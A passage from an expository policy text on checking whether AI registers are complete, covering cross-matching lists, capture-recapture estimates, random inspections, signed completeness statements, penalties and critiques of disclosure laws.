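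A register can hide an important entry among trivial ones. Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems and found that 86% were for internal efficiency. Alongside chatbots and transcription tools, the register lists a border agency system that flags high-risk travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed. The researchers could pick it out because the register records those data banks, whereas a list of names would have shown only an obscure acronym among hundreds of entries.

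A list can also look harmless because the sensitive systems are missing. Peljto and colleagues report the criticism that Amsterdam and Helsinki registered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

### Matching a list with other records

Searching contracts may find AI missing from a list, but the IRS audit suggests that it may not find all of it. The agency's inventory had omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials said they hadn't known ID.me was using any. Procurement staff warned that a keyword search might miss such cases, because contracts describe the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. But an official who had tested keyword searches thought they were feasible. The IRS also had software, listed in its AI inventory, that could search the full text of its contracts.

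Tools belonging to the agency's criminal investigators were missing too. The investigators said they might have left them out because an entry would inappropriately reveal information to people outside law enforcement. GAO made good use of existence disclosure when it suggested listing such tools in general terms in the main internal inventory and keeping the details in a separate one.

An easy way to check a list is to compare it with older editions. FedScoop noticed that the FBI's use of Amazon's image-recognition software was in the 2023 inventory but not in the 2024 one. Internal lists can also help. The Small Business Administration published seven uses in 2026, but it had shown auditors an unpublished list of 21 from 2024, FedScoop reported. Officials said that by March 2025 all 21 had ended, been paused or never started. That may be true, but the auditors could ask for an explanation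 only because they had the older list.

Separate registers can also be checked against one another. Four US states require data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to register. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?* describes how the group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation combined the states' lists in April 2025 and found 750 brokers. Of these, 291 had not registered in California and 524 had not in Texas. The two groups did not claim that these brokers had broken the law, because the states define brokers differently and a company that handles only Texans' data needn't register in California. The comparison gave regulators hundreds of names to ask about, but this method cannot identify brokers that have not registered in any state.

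A mismatch is meaningful only if the missing item belonged on the list. The 5% coverage figure for the Dutch register, for example, comes from a Netherlands Court of Audit count that included 167 experiments and 141 systems that organisations had stopped using. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* adds that not every AI system had to be registered. Coverage of the systems that belonged there was therefore probably higher, though the audit doesn't show by how much.

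### Estimating what both lists miss

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many systems are on neither. Suppose a register has 60 systems, an independent search finds 40, and 12 are on both. The register contains 12 of the 40 that the search found, or 30%. If it contains the same share of all systems, its 60 entries are 30% of the total:

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists together name 88 different systems (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 of the estimated 200 are on neither. Chance alone makes this estimate imprecise, because only 12 systems are on both lists. If we treat the 40 as a random sample, the 95% range for the share of all systems on the list of 60 is roughly 18% to 45%, which puts the total between about 130 and 330.

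Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, trace the method to a Dane who estimated the number of plaice in a fjord in the 1890s. They tested it on deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 on both lists, so the formula gives an estimate of 246 deaths in total. The two lists together named 214 people, which implies that they had missed 32. When the researchers searched two compensation registers, they found 32 more.

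That result was partly luck. Some deaths may be missing from all four registers, and pairing the inspectorate with one of the compensation registers instead gave an estimate of 265. Both estimates were still much closer to the number found than the inspectorate's own count was.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a system neither more nor less likely to be on the other. For AI this is often false. A researcher searches news stories and contracts, and agencies may be most careful to register the tools that journalists already know about. Famous tools then appear on both lists and obscure ones on neither. Suppose the true total is 200 and the lists still have 60 and 40 entries:

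| How the lists relate | Systems on both | Estimated total | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search tends to find registered systems | 24 | 100 | 60% |
| The lists are independent | 12 | 200 | 30% |
| The search tends to find unregistered systems | 6 | 400 | 15% |

In the first row, the register looks twice as complete as it is. A Belgian study of Legionnaires' disease had this problem. The microbiologists who supplied its second list were also legally required to report cases to the official register, so that register probably looked more complete than it was. New York's and Illinois's registers of AI developers could mislead in the same way. Law-abiding companies with offices in both states will file in both, so the two lists could match perfectly even if secretive companies file in neither.

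A third list helps. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources and describes a simple way to check whether the first two lists overlap more than chance would predict, using only the cases on the third. This still can't reveal a system that no list could ever contain.

Errors in the lists also affect the estimate. If ten of the 40 systems that the search found were ordinary spreadsheets, and none of those was on the register, the estimate should be 60 × 30 / 12 = 150. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), which uses remote sensing to audit registers of rooftop solar panels, checks a sample of detections and corrects the raw count. A satellite search for AI data centres would need a similar correction, because some large buildings with cooling towers hold ordinary servers.

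Missed matches also inflate the estimated total. If a researcher fails to recognise four of the 12 shared systems because their names differ, she will estimate 300 systems instead of 200. Peljto and colleagues report that the same application sometimes appears on several German platforms under different names. As a remedy, *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability* by Buckley, Byrne and colleagues proposes unique identifiers for AI systems and their operators, modelled on the codes that identify companies in finance.

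Canada would be a good place to try the method. CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* describes a list of 303 automated tools that Joanna Redden, a professor at Western University, compiled from news reports, parliamentary documents and information requests. Anyone comparing it with the 409 entries in the government's register would first have to remove tools that were discontinued before the register began.

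### Inspections, insiders and penalties

Random inspection can check a list without a second list to compare it with. In New York City, 39 agencies reported no tools for 2025. Suppose eight of those reports were false. An inspector who picked ten of the 39 agencies at random and searched them thoroughly would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one false report. Unlike a search prompted by press coverage, the results would also give a fair estimate of how many of the 39 reports were false.

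An auditor who samples an AI company's logs for unreported incidents could look for undeclared models at the same time. She could list the models that ran on the company's chips on the days she sampled and check whether each one appears in the company's filings. Anyone who altered the logs to hide a model would also have to change the internal computing bills to match.

A signed statement that nothing is missing takes very little effort. The federal notice that an agency uses no AI is already a statement of this kind, but an agency that lists one tool and leaves out nine makes no explicit claim that its list is complete. If a named official had to certify completeness after a reasonable search, that official would be answerable for an omission. The statement should describe the search, since an IRS official could honestly have signed without knowing about ID.me. Organisations with nothing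 to list should sign one too. Only 42 of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies are on its register, and a reader can't tell whether the others have no AI or have not reported it.

For internal models, an employee may be the only person who can report an omission. A duty to name each model would make this much easier than it is under California's law, because she would only have to check whether the model she used every day was in the filing, without having to judge whether it was dangerous. If the filing is confidential, she can't read it, so the company should have to show its staff which models it has declared.

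Penalties work only alongside these checks. If a company expects a 5% chance of discovery, staying off New York's register for a year costs it $18,250 on average. At the $1 million a day in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, it would cost $18.25 million. But a heavy fine for any imperfect entry could discourage late disclosure. IRS officials told GAO that they would rather receive an entry with only a name, contacts and a business unit than no entry at all. GAO had good reason to want the other fields, but the officials were right if the aim is to find out what exists. A sensible law would punish concealment much more severely than an incomplete form.

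### Three disclosure fallacies

Even a complete list may change nothing. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy: Three Disclosure Fallacies*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that laws requiring developers to describe their training data fail because of gaps in specification, enforcement and impact. They focus mainly on California's AB 2013.

The specification gap is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and what it requires people to disclose. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data include personal information. Someone who wants to know whether her own information is included would need to query the data, and the researchers found no current law that requires such access.

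This criticism is weaker for existence disclosure, because a law meant to tell officials which models exist can require their names. It still applies when drafters choose the wrong reporting unit, as in New York, where the register is part of a law about frontier models but lists companies. The criticism applies even more strongly when a government presents a list of names as a way for citizens to challenge decisions, because a challenge requires an explanation and a route of appeal.

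Shen and colleagues illustrate the enforcement gap with American food labels. In 1994 the FDA took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet the FDA and the Department of Agriculture both stopped using random sampling to verify labels. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation.

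This argument applies almost completely to registers of AI systems. The researchers distinguish between checking that a developer used the data it disclosed and checking that it disclosed everything. The second check is very difficult for someone who doesn't know what to look for. An inspector can usually confirm a register entry by asking to see the system, so nearly all the difficulty lies in finding omissions. The incentives are similar too. A developer that admits to training on copyrighted books may invite a lawsuit, so it may prefer to risk the penalty for silence. An agency that declares a high-impact use takes on extra safeguards, and may make the same calculation.

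The impact gap remains when disclosures are accurate but nobody changes their behaviour. Readers may not understand the disclosures, or may have no better product to choose. Companies may also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After US law required labels to disclose sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because listing it was less likely to bring a penalty than leaving it out. The same could happen to an AI register with large fines for omitted entries and no penalty for trivial ones, so a regulator should be able to reject trivial entries.

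A short notice avoids most of the difficulty people have in understanding disclosures, but their lack of alternatives is a bigger problem. A claimant can't take her claim to another benefits agency, and customers can't boycott a model that isn't for sale, so pressure has to come from regulators, courts, legislators and journalists. Shen and colleagues likewise recommend designing disclosure for intermediaries who can analyse it.

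Registration may have some effect even if nobody reads the entries. Peljto and colleagues describe research by Nieuwenhuizen in the Netherlands, where watchdogs found the published entries of limited use, but filling them in had made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. A form that asked only for the system's name would probably prompt much less of this reflection.
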